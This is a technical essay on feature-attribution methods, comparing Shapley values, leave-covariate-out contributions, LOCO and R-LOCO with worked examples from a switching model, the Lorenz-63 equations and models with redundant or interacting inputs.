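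| Second | Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley value and the leave-covariate-out contribution agree completely under one convention, but under the other, the Shapley value ranks the unused $x_3$ first. The choice of convention affects only one of the leave-covariate-out numbers, though that number is arbitrary.

Something similar happens with real data. Lemhadri and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to credit applications and explained one applicant's score against each of two reference cases. Both references fell in the same final group of the tree, so they had the same prediction. Yet the age of the applicant's oldest account had a Shapley value of zero with one reference and −0.08 with the other.

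Averaging out is therefore the safer way to remove an input from a model that switches between rules. It gives 0.25, the average of the two values that mean replacement can give, as expected when each rule covers half of the population.

### What the theorem shows

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general result for models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a separate linear rule in each one. The inputs must be independent. Their formula has two parts, but for an input that plays no role in drawing the boxes, one part vanishes and the rest simplifies to

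$$\phi_j = \big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)\sum_k q_k\, a_{j,k}.$$

Here $a_{j,k}$ is the coefficient of input $j$ in rule $k$, and $q_k$ is the chance that rule $k$ applies, averaged over the sets of inputs that might be known. The $q_k$ sum to 1. In the switching model, they are ¾ for the rule that applied and ¼ for the other. The Shapley value multiplies the input's distance from its mean by the average of its coefficients under all the rules, weighted by $q_k$, whereas the leave-covariate-out contribution uses only the coefficient from the rule that applied.

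Amoukou and Brunel state the implication more strongly. They write that Shapley values can credit an input that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant", and their abstract describes these inputs as ones that do not influence the model's output. Taken literally, this is false. If the function never uses an input, all its coefficients are zero and the boundaries between rules don't depend on it, so the formula gives it zero, as it does for $x_5$ in the example.

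The explanation is that they count an input as globally important only if it helps to draw the boundaries between boxes, as $x_6$ does. By that definition $x_3$ is globally irrelevant, even though the model adds it to the prediction in half of all cases. The theorem shows that Shapley values can credit an input that the model uses only in other boxes. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021), an earlier paper with the same example, puts this better by concluding that Shapley explanations are not truly local.

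"Sparsity" can mean two things. Lemhadri and colleagues require only that an input the model never uses gets zero, and they note that SHAP and integrated gradients meet this requirement while LIME does not. In 46 of 1,000 LIME runs on their credit example, some input absent from the tree scored higher than one of the six inputs in it. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, set a stricter requirement, that an input should get zero whenever changing it would not alter the output for the case at hand.

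Leave-covariate-out contributions meet this stricter requirement under both mean replacement and averaging out. If no value of the input would change the prediction, replacing the input with its mean or averaging over its values leaves the prediction the same. Refitting can violate the requirement, because the new model may treat the case differently.

Bladen and colleagues measured the leak on data much like Amoukou and Brunel's. The outcome equalled $v_1$ when $v_3$ was positive and $v_2$ when it was negative, plus a little noise. They trained a random forest on 400 cases, looked only at cases where $v_1$ had no effect, and scaled each method's attributions so that the largest was 1. Over 50 simulations, the average size of the attribution to $v_1$ was 0.168 for SHAP, 0.280 for LIME, and 0.043 for their own method, CLIQUE. CLIQUE replaces one input with a range of its possible values and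 averages the increase in the model's error.

The figure for SHAP is almost exactly what the algebra predicts. An unused input gets a quarter of its value, a used one gets three quarters, and the average size of $v_1$ is one half. After scaling, the predicted figure is $(\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14)/\tfrac34 \approx 0.167$. The leak is therefore a property of the Shapley value, and better estimation would not remove it. Bladen and colleagues don't think the leak is necessarily a flaw, and they warn against reading their comparison as a general ranking of methods. They also found that LIME does much better with a narrower neighbourhood than its default.

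### The defence: the other rule could have applied

A defender of the Shapley value can say that $x_3$ deserves its credit. The prediction of 0.9 is compared with an average of 0, which includes all the cases where the second rule applied. For someone who doesn't yet know $x_6$, learning that $x_3 = 0.9$ properly raises the expected prediction by 0.45. The Shapley value of 0.225 reflects this increase, because Shapley values measure how informative each fact is when the facts arrive in no particular order.

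The defender can add that the Shapley values sum to 0.9, the amount to be explained, while the leave-covariate-out contributions sum to 1.15. The excess is the 0.25 for the switch, which is added to full credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ even though those two only counted because of the switch. To give the switch any credit and keep the total at 0.9, a method has to give less credit to other covariates.

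This is a fair account of what the number means, but it fits the lender's case badly. The employee knows that they are an employee, and so does the lender. If the letter gives the turnover of a side business as one of the reasons for the score, the employee may try to raise that turnover, and the score won't move. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that Shapley values simply measure something other than relevance, and answers that it is hard to think of a meaning that would keep such numbers from misleading people who make decisions. (Its examples, like those in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), come from a separate line of criticism based on formal logic.)

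$x_3$ gets credit because the other rule "could have applied", but that credit is 0.225 whether $x_6$ is −0.01 or −0.99. One might expect the other rule to matter more when the switch was close to flipping. The leave-covariate-out contribution of the switch has the same fault, since it stays at 0.25 throughout.

A better defence is to keep the Shapley value and change the reference population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that the Shapley value's formal properties still hold when the reference population consists of nearby cases. In a crude version of their idea, we compare our case only with others whose $x_6$ lies between −0.9 and 0.1. The second rule then covers a tenth of the reference population, and the attribution to $x_3$ falls from 0.225 to 0.045, below the 0.095 for $x_2$. For a case with $x_6$ close to zero, a similar window would include many more cases from the other side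 of zero, so the attribution to $x_3$ would fall less, which seems right. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer the method as a complement to ordinary Shapley values, and it requires someone to choose the width of the neighbourhood.

*GRANITE* looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree. It proves that two attribution methods that remove inputs in the same way can differ only because of interactions, so they must agree in a region without interactions. In the switching model, this region is the set of cases with $x_6 \le 0$. Compared with other cases in that region, our case has Shapley values of 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and its leave-covariate-out contributions are the same. However, neither method attributes anything to the switch, because it is in the same position in every case in the comparison.

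This weakens the argument from sparsity, because a Shapley value computed over the right population is just as sparse. The leave-covariate-out contribution is still more practical, because it doesn't require finding the regions first. It is zero for $x_3$ even when the reference population includes everyone, because the calculation never leaves out $x_3$ and $x_6$ together.

### R-LOCO: explaining a case by its group

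Amoukou and Brunel don't propose the leave-covariate-out contribution as the remedy. Their method, R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), builds on LOCO importance, which measures the loss of accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Fit a model with all the inputs, and then one more model for each input, with that input left out.
2. For every case in the data, compute how much worse the prediction gets when each input is missing. With six inputs, this turns each case into a list of six changes in loss.
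3. Group together cases whose lists are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Average the lists within each group. The result is the explanation for every member of the group.

A new case joins the group whose members are closest to it in the original inputs.

Under squared error, with perfect models and an outcome that equals $f(x)$, the change in loss for an input is the square of its leave-covariate-out contribution. Our case has the list 0.64, 0.01, 0, 0, 0 and 0.0625. Averaged over groups of cases, the lists look like this:

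| Cases averaged | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule applies | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Second rule applies | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| All cases (plain LOCO) | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅙ | 0 | ⅓ |

Plain LOCO can't show which pair of inputs the model used for a particular case, but R-LOCO can if it finds the right groups. Amoukou and Brunel prove that when a group lies entirely within one box, its explanation depends only on the rule in that box. Their proof covers inputs that don't define the boundaries between boxes. It can't extend to the switch, because the switch's contribution depends on what both rules would have predicted. If a group includes some cases from another box, the error grows with their share.

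Grouping cases by changes in loss works better than grouping them by inputs. Only $x_6$ distinguishes the two sets of cases, and the other five inputs are noise. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict which group a case belonged to. For R-LOCO's groups, the tree split first on whether $x_6$ was above zero. For groups formed from the raw inputs, it split first on $x_5$, which the model doesn't use.

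R-LOCO meets the demand for sparsity, but unlike the leave-covariate-out contribution, it does not respond to how unusual a value is. It assigns ⅓ to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, although $x_1 = 0.8$ supplied nearly all of this prediction and $x_2 = 0.1$ very little. Squaring also discards the signs. The gradient, too, does not respond to how unusual a value is.

Amoukou and Brunel report that squaring the differences can hide which rule a model is using. The model $f = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$ predicts $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. If both inputs are symmetric around zero, removing either one leaves an average prediction of zero. The list of squared differences is then $(x_2^2, x_2^2)$ under both rules, so no clustering algorithm can use it to separate them. They suggest adding the signed differences, which are the leave-covariate-out contributions, to the list.

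The repair doesn't work when $x_2$ is symmetric around zero. A case with $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ and a case with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.6$ both have a prediction of −0.6. They follow different rules, but both have contributions of −0.6 and −0.6, so their extended lists are identical. The signs only separate positive predictions from negative ones. In this model, confusing the rules does little harm to R-LOCO's own explanations, since both rules use the same inputs to the same degree. But it would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether increasing $x_2$ raises or lowers the prediction.

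### The test against the model's own equation

Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three models over 50 runs. The simplest was the switching model above. The second had the same structure but ten inputs, with three in use at a time, some of them squared or under a square root. The third had two switches, each of which selected one of two products of inputs, so four inputs were in use at a time. They left the switches out of the scoring. For a case that used $k$ inputs, they took each method's $k$ highest-ranked inputs, ignoring signs, and counted how many of them the case used.

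| Method | Switching model | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| Shapley value | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Plain LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the true groups supplied in advance, R-LOCO scored 100, 100 and 94 percent, so most of its errors came from the clustering.

The 41 percent reported for the Shapley value on the switching model is suspiciously low, since picking two of $x_1$ to $x_5$ at random would score 40 percent. By the formulas above, an unused input can outrank a used one only if it is more than three times as far from zero, and over all cases exact Shapley values would find about 80 percent of the inputs in use. Bladen and colleagues' measurement on a similar model fits those formulas closely. The reported figure therefore can't be right for exact Shapley values scored in this way. After a correction, R-LOCO would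 still lead with 97 percent, but the Shapley value would move from last place to second, far ahead of plain LOCO. Amoukou and Brunel's conclusion that the Shapley value performs much like a global method would then not hold for this model.

Amoukou and Brunel used the model's own equation as the reference in this experiment. They knew which inputs had nonzero coefficients in each case and graded every method, including plain and regional LOCO, against that list. The experiment is therefore not a precedent for using a leave-one-out measure as the ground truth, and Amoukou and Brunel say that variable importance has no ground truth because it has several definitions.

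Neither the single-case leave-covariate-out contribution nor the gradient was tested, but anyone with the three equations can work out how they would score. Apart from coincidences of probability zero, both are nonzero for every input in use and exactly zero for the rest, so both would score 100 percent on all three models. Lemhadri and colleagues make the same observation about gradients and simple additive models. R-LOCO had a harder task because it worked only from a table of inputs and predictions, without querying the model.

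A test that checks only which inputs the model used for a case can't distinguish the leave-covariate-out contribution from the gradient. It also doesn't measure whether a method gives a coefficient of 0.8 more credit than one of 0.1, or how much credit the method gives the switch.

Real data have no known equation to check explanations against, so Amoukou and Brunel trained a standard tree-based model on each of two public datasets, on diabetes and Californian house prices. They set to zero the inputs that each method ranked most important for each case and measured how much the error grew. They then repeated this with the least important inputs, which should raise the error only a little if the method is good. R-LOCO did best throughout on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it did best for the top three inputs, after which a rival regional method was slightly ahead. R-LOCO also chose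 the least important housing inputs best. But R-LOCO scores inputs by the accuracy lost when they are missing, which is close to what this test measures.

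## The Lorenz-63 system: explanations checked against known equations

Amoukou and Brunel wrote the switching model themselves so that they would know which inputs each prediction used. Physics offers models that nobody designed to make a point about explanations. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations, a drastic simplification of how a fluid moves when it is warmer at the bottom than at the top:

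$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Here $x$ describes how fast the fluid turns over, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences within it. Each equation gives the rate of change of one variable. As the variables change, the point $(x, y, z)$ traces two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. It circles one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other, at times that look random although the equations contain no randomness. The system is chaotic, which means that two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different ones.

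The Lorenz-63 system is a useful test because its equations determine what a forecast should be and how it should respond to each variable. The products $xz$ and $xy$ also make the effect of one variable depend on another, and explanation methods differ in how they handle such interactions.

### Seven methods and three references

Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast $x$, $y$ and $z$ 0.25 time units ahead from their current values. Its forecasts accounted for 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data. They applied seven explanation methods to the network: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, exact Shapley values, and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the units that produced it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values used the mean state as their reference.

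The known equations supplied reference values for checking the explanation methods. A calculation that meteorologists call the tangent-linear model follows a tiny disturbance along a trajectory to find the rate at which each forecast value changes with each starting value. These rates were the reference for the gradient. Multiplying them by the state gave the reference for gradient times input and relevance propagation, and accumulating them along a path from a baseline state gave the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

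Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Signs matched in 90 to 100 percent of cases against the right reference and in 65 to 76 percent against a mismatched one. Sizes separated the families more sharply, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 against the right reference and 0.19 to 0.33 otherwise. (These correlations omit one version of relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions.)

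Much of this agreement follows from the design, because each reference uses the same formula as the method being tested, with the true rates in place of the network's. A high score therefore shows that the network learned the right rates, not that the formula is a good way to explain a forecast.

More surprisingly, explanations departed most from their references on the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best, and came closer to them near the crossing, where its forecasts were worse. Higgs and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the network has learned the dynamics correctly, since in a calm region many wrong sensitivities still produce a good forecast. Part of the pattern may come from their score, which compares the overall direction of two tables of rates. Near the crossing, one direction of growth dominates the true table, which makes it easier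 to match than a table with several directions of similar weight.

If an explanation disagrees with a reference computed from physics, the explanation method may be misleading, or it may accurately describe a network that learned the wrong physics. A leave-covariate-out contribution computed on the network itself avoids this ambiguity because it measures what that network does.

However, Higgs and colleagues did not test such a measure. The closest method they mention, masking patches of a rainfall map, appears only in their review of other work. They also do not discuss sparsity, and their score for signs excludes every entry whose reference value is zero. They approve of small attributions near the mean, but warn that a variable can look important merely because it lies far from the chosen reference.

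### A different "LC"

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) comes closer to the proposal, but its reference is likelihood compensation (LC), which is easily mistaken for leave-covariate-out contributions. The paper compares LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values with LC, which Idé and Abe chose because it is both sparse and "deviation-sensitive". The deviation is the gap between the prediction and the observed outcome. LC searches for a small change to the inputs that would make the prediction fit that outcome, with a penalty that pushes minor changes to zero.

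In one test, Idé and Abe kept the inputs fixed and switched the observed outcome from +1 to −1. The LC score for the first input changed sign, while every other method's scores stayed the same. That is a good reason to prefer LC for explaining errors, but LC does not use an input's distance from its mean. The Z-score, which measures only that distance, matched LC on 20 to 30 percent of the top inputs across three datasets, while the other methods matched it on 60 to 100 percent.

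Neither paper proposes the leave-covariate-out contribution as a reference. The following calculation illustrates the idea on one of Lorenz's equations and is not a result from either paper.

### One rate of change, worked by hand

The model is the third Lorenz equation, $f(x, y, z) = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$, and the state is $x = 5$, $y = 8$, $z = 20$. At this state, $z$ changes at a rate of $40 - 53.3 = -13.3$. On chaotic trajectories, $x$ and $y$ average zero (Goluskin, 2016, *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*), and $z$ averages about 23.5. The rate at this mean state is $-62.7$, so the difference to explain is 49.3.

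| Method | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8 | 5 | −2.7 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 40 | 40 | −53.3 | 26.7 |
| Gradient times distance from the mean | 40 | 40 | 9.3 | 89.3 |
| Leave-covariate-out contribution | 40 | 40 | 9.3 | 89.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 20 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 9.3 | 49.3 |

The gradient for $z$ is negative because a higher $z$ makes $z$ fall faster. The contribution of $z$ is $-\tfrac{8}{3}(20 - 23.5) = 9.3$, which is positive because $z$ is 3.5 below its mean and so falls more slowly than it would at the mean. If the reference value is zero instead of the mean, as in gradient times input, $z$ is far above the reference and the contribution becomes $-53.3$. A test that scored signs against the leave-covariate-out contribution would mark the gradient wrong on $z$, although both values are correct.

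In the Lorenz equations, a variable's leave-covariate-out contribution to a rate of change equals the gradient times the variable's distance from its mean. Each equation is linear in any one variable when the other two are held fixed, and the measure replaces only one value with its mean. The measure therefore belongs to the gradient-times-input family here and adds no information beyond the gradient and the means. The match is not exact for a forecast 0.25 time units ahead, which depends nonlinearly on the starting values.

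### The same 40, counted twice

The leave-covariate-out contributions add up to 40 more than the difference to be explained. This excess is the product $xy$, which is counted twice because setting either $x$ or $y$ to zero removes all of it. Setting both to zero takes the rate from $-13.3$ to $-53.3$, so the pair together contributes 40, the same as either variable by itself.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* gives the size of such an interaction for a product term with coefficient $\beta_{ij}$ and reference values $b_i$ and $b_j$:

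$$\beta_{ij}\,(x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j).$$

For the third equation this is $5 \times 8 = 40$. The interaction disappears when either variable is at its reference value, and it grows with both distances, so double counting is worst in the unusual states that people most want explained. Across Lorenz's three equations, the leave-covariate-out contributions for the same state are:

| Rate of change | x | y | z | Sum | Difference to explain |
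|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −50 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| dy/dt | 40 | −8 | 17.5 | 49.5 | 32 |
| dz/dt | 40 | 40 | 9.3 | 89.3 | 49.3 |

The first equation is linear, so its contributions add up, and the contribution of $z$ is exactly zero because the equation doesn't contain it. In the second, the interaction between $x$ and $z$ is 17.5, and the sum is too high by that amount. The error can also be negative. If $z$ were 27, as far above its mean as it is now below it, the interaction would be $-17.5$, and the contributions to $dy/dt$ would sum to $-20.5$ instead of $-3$.

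The sum of leave-one-out contributions counts a product of three inputs three times. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that recognises a study room from its objects. A book adds 3 to the score, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2, so a room with all three scores 5. Leaving out one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9. The Shapley value splits the joint 2 equally, so the book gets about 3.67 and the others 0.67 each.

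### Double counting in LOCO importance

Averaging over a population does not remove the problem. Suppose an outcome is

$$Y = 2ab + c + \text{noise},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. The inputs explain a variance of 5, of which the product supplies 4 and $c$ supplies 1. Without $a$, the best prediction is $c$ alone, because $b$ gives no hint of whether the product will be positive or negative. The squared error therefore rises by 4. It also rises by 4 without $b$, and by 1 without $c$. The LOCO importances sum to 9.

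mlr-org, which publishes machine-learning software for the R language, ran this example with small neural networks and two extra inputs that had no effect. With ten refits in each of three splits of the data, $a$, $b$ and $c$ scored 4.0, 3.9 and 1.3. Leaving out $a$ and $b$ together cost 3.2 in another run. That is somewhat below the theoretical 4 and far below the sum of their separate scores.

On a single split, the results were much worse. The three scores were 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8, and the two useless inputs scored −0.8 and −0.6. The full network had trained badly. Its error was 1.64, of which noise accounts for 0.25, and many of the refitted networks had lower errors by chance. When mlr-org repeated the calculation on the same split, the useless inputs scored +0.5 and +0.7. With refitting, an input that does nothing can get a large score of either sign, so the leave-covariate-out contribution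 no longer gives such inputs a score of exactly zero, which was a reason to use it.

With independent inputs and squared error, the ideal version of LOCO importance equals the total Sobol' index, which counts all the variance from an interaction toward each input involved. The first-order Sobol' index counts only the variance that an input explains alone.

| Measure | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
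| Variance explained alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the variance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| LOCO importance | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Only the Shapley row adds up to 5. But the first and last rows together show that $a$ contributes nothing alone but is essential when the other inputs are present, and that $c$ contributes the same amount in both cases. The 2 in the Shapley row could equally belong to an input that contributes 2 by itself.

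### Does a reference have to add up?

Additivity matters most to people who must explain a total. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) divides an investment portfolio's results among the decisions behind them. It treats "full attribution" as a desired property and notes that leave-one-out attribution can lack it. In its example, leave-one-out attribution gives both inputs zero, which can happen when each input can substitute for the other. Contributions that sum to zero, or to twice the returns, are of little use to someone explaining a year's returns to a client.

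Deng and colleagues argue for additivity as a matter of fairness. They hold that an input should be credited with all of its independent effect, that only the inputs involved in an interaction should get a share of it, and that those shares should sum to the interaction. The Shapley value and integrated gradients meet all three conditions, while leaving out one input at a time meets only the first two.

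The third condition does not determine how much each variable contributes. For $dz/dt$, crediting all 40 to $x$ would satisfy it, and so would any other split between $x$ and $y$. The Shapley value is 20 for each because it treats the two alike. But replacing $x$ by its mean changes the rate by 40 if $y$ is 8 and by 0 if $y$ is at its mean. The 20 is the average of these two changes, and neither replacement produces it. Anyone with the equation can check the 40 by changing only the value of $x$.

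Scaling the leave-covariate-out contributions down until they sum to 49.3 wrongly reduces the contribution of $z$, which takes no part in the double-counted interaction. The scaled contributions are 22.1 for $x$, 22.1 for $y$ and 5.2 for $z$, but every method in the table that measures from the mean gave 9.3 for $z$.

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) argues that one number per input is not enough. About 71 percent of the explanations in its benchmark contained interactions, which additive explanations would hide. That share may be somewhat too high, because the method used to detect interactions sometimes reported them for models that had none. Listing interactions separately still works well for Lorenz's third equation, where the explanation would give 0 to $x$ alone, 0 to $y$ alone, 40 to the pair and 9.3 to $z$. These numbers sum to 49.3, and each reflects the structure of the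 equation. Such explanations can become long, however, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

Whether a reference needs additivity thus depends on its purpose. Shares of a total must sum to that total, but the effects of separate removals need not, just as the losses in value from removing a car's engine and from removing its wheels need not sum to the value of the car. Judging one kind of number by the other can make correct values look wrong. Under a leave-covariate-out reference, the Shapley values for $x$ and $y$ in $dz/dt$ would each be wrong by half, although they are exactly what the Shapley definition requires.

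Comparing only ranks would hide this disagreement in $dz/dt$, but in other cases the ranks themselves differ. Suppose $y$ were 12 instead of 8, and consider $dy/dt$. Leaving out one variable at a time would give $z$ a contribution of 17.5 and $y$ a contribution of $-12$, so $z$ would rank higher by magnitude. The Shapley value would give $z$ only half of its interaction with $x$, or 8.75, and rank it below $y$, though neither ranking would be wrong.

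### A mean state that the system never visits

All of these numbers depend on the mean state. Higgs and colleagues caution that a mean state may not be realisable, and in the Lorenz system it is not. When $x$ and $y$ are both zero, their rates of change are also zero, so they stay at zero forever while $z$ shrinks towards zero. A chaotic trajectory keeps circling and crossing between the lobes, so it can never have passed through such a state. The true forecast from the mean state, 0.25 time units ahead, is $x = y = 0$ and $z \approx 12.1$. The network had to estimate this forecast without ever having seen a state like the mean state on a chaotic trajectory.

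An all-zero reference is slightly easier to justify than the mean state. Higgs and colleagues object that the system never visits the all-zero state either, but Goluskin counts it as part of the attractor, the set of states that the system settles into, and says that chaotic trajectories come arbitrarily close to it, though very rarely. The mean state lies outside the attractor, because $z$ grows without limit when the system is traced backwards in time from there, whereas the attractor is bounded.

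This is less damaging to the leave-covariate-out contribution than to integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which both evaluate the model at the mean state. Leaving out one variable at a time never evaluates it there, because the other two variables keep their observed values. The resulting combinations, such as $x = 0$ with $y = 8$ and $z = 20$, may still be unusual.

Averaging out avoids the mean state, which considerably changes the difference to explain. Goluskin shows that the average of $xy$ must equal $\tfrac{8}{3}$ times the average of $z$, or about 62.7, because the rate of change of a bounded quantity must average zero over time. The average rate is therefore 0, while the rate at the average state is $-62.7$. The prediction of $-13.3$ is below the average rate, so the difference to explain is now $-13.3$ instead of $+49.3$.

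| Method, averaging out | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-covariate-out contribution | 40 | 40 | 9.3 | 89.3 |
| Shapley value | −11.3 | −11.3 | 9.3 | −13.3 |

The leave-covariate-out contributions are unchanged, but the Shapley values for $x$ and $y$ have changed sign. The product $xy$ is 40 here and averages 62.7, so $x$ and $y$ together lower the rate from its usual level. Averaging out both at once gives a joint contribution of $-22.7$. Someone looking only at the separate contributions, $+40$ each, would think that $x$ and $y$ raise the rate.

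Leaving out $y$ averages over all its values, including many that rarely occur when $x$ is 5. In this system, the average of $x^2$ equals the average of $xy$, so the best linear estimate of $y$ from $x$ is $x$ itself. Replacing $y = 8$ with that estimate, 5, instead of with its overall mean reduces the contribution of $y$ from 40 to 15.

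## Inputs that can stand in for one another

Leaving out one input at a time counts the joint effect of two inputs twice when they multiply, but not at all when either would be enough by itself. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or a recent missed payment, and one applicant has both. If either is left out, the other still leads to a refusal, so each has a leave-covariate-out contribution of zero. If the model uses no other inputs, every contribution in the explanation of this refusal is zero.

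### Two sufficient reasons

Let $a = 1$ stand for a bankruptcy, $b = 1$ for a missed payment and a prediction of 1 for a refusal. The rule "a or b" is then

$$f(a, b) = a + b - ab.$$

The applicant with both has a prediction of 1, compared with 0 for someone with neither.

| Method, reference (0, 0) | Bankruptcy | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | not meaningful |
| Leave-covariate-out contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
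| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

In the Shapley calculation, whichever fact is added first moves the prediction from 0 to 1 and the other then changes nothing, so each gets half the credit. The gradient does no better than leaving out an input, because the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is zero here.

Removing $a$ by mean replacement, averaging out or refitting gives it a contribution of zero in each case, because the prediction is 1 for every value of $a$ as long as $b = 1$.

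The zeros correctly show that changing either input alone would not change the decision. An applicant who got the bankruptcy struck from the record would still be refused, and may want to know that. But a reader who takes a zero to mean "ignore this input" will conclude that neither fact mattered, and a lender who has to give reasons for the refusal will find none in these contributions.

This is a more serious problem for using leave-covariate-out contributions as a reference than double counting, which at least attributes the result to the right inputs. Judged against these contributions, a method that always returned zero for every input would count as exactly right about this refusal, while the Shapley value would count as wrong about the only two inputs that mattered.

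The problem arises in individual cases, and looking at many applicants shows that both inputs matter. For an applicant with a bankruptcy and no missed payment, the bankruptcy contributes 1. If bankruptcies and missed payments each affect 10 percent of applicants independently, the ideal LOCO importance of bankruptcy under squared error is $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, because bankruptcy matters whenever there is no missed payment.

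### The same information twice in the data

Redundancy can also come from the data, in which case looking at more cases may not help. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's income as reported on a tax return, $x_2$ is the same income as reported by an employer, and the two are always equal. Both have a mean of zero after rescaling, and our applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 2$. Three different models would make the same prediction for every applicant, including 6 for this one. Each pair below gives the attribution of $x_1$ and then of $x_2$.

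| Model | Leaving out one input, mean replacement | Leaving out one input, refitting | Shapley value, mean replacement | Shapley value, averaging given the known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| $5x_1 - 2x_2$ | (10, −4) | (0, 0) | (10, −4) | (3, 3) |

A model refitted without $x_1$ learns to predict $3x_2$, and the prediction stays at 6. Averaging over the values of $x_1$ that are plausible given $x_2$ also leaves the prediction at 6, since the only plausible value is 2. Both methods assign each copy a contribution of zero, whichever model the lender uses.

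Mean replacement avoids the false zeros, but its result depends on which of the three equivalent models training happened to produce. For the third model, it gives $x_2$ a contribution of $-4$, although every real applicant has the same income on both forms. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, came across such a model in a simulation. They trained a linear model on 7,000 cases in which $x_2$ was an almost exact copy of $x_1$ and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is close to zero in the original data, but shuffling the values of either input made the predictions worse, so both looked relevant.

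That result is useful to an auditor but misleading to a scientist. The answer here depends on whether we use mean replacement or refitting, a choice that made no difference for the "or" rule.

Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but partial correlation still lowers their LOCO importance, though by less than exact copying would. In a linear model, suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, with coefficient $\beta$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $x_1$. If both inputs have a variance of 1, the ideal LOCO importance of $x_1$ is $\beta^2(1 - \rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.9, this is $0.19\beta^2$, less than a fifth of the value for uncorrelated inputs.

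*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects to this decline and to the values a Shapley measure gives instead. This measure is, in effect, the average squared Shapley value of single predictions. For the same model, it equals $(1 - \tfrac34\rho^2)\beta^2$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac14\rho^2\beta^2$ for $x_2$, or $0.39\beta^2$ and $0.20\beta^2$ at a correlation of 0.9. An input with a coefficient of zero therefore gets about half as much importance as the input that determines the outcome. The paper holds that importance should equal the squared coefficient, and it rejects both measures because they don't meet that standard.

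### Four cases for LOCO importance and the Shapley value

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make the most thorough comparison of the two under correlation. (Wasserman is also one of the statisticians who introduced LOCO.) Their Shapley value divides up explained variance instead of a single prediction. They use the model

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$$

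and ask how important $X_1$ is, with a variance of 1. The inputs are either independent or identical to one another.

| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | LOCO importance of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | independent | 0 | 0 |
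| 4 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | identical | 0 | $(d-1)^2\gamma^2/d$ |

Both measures are correct when the inputs are independent. In case 2, $X_1$ is the only input in the equation, yet its LOCO value is zero, and its Shapley value is very small if $d$ is large. In case 4, $X_1$ isn't in the equation, but its Shapley value can be large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion and conclude that it also affects Shapley values, contrary to some claims.

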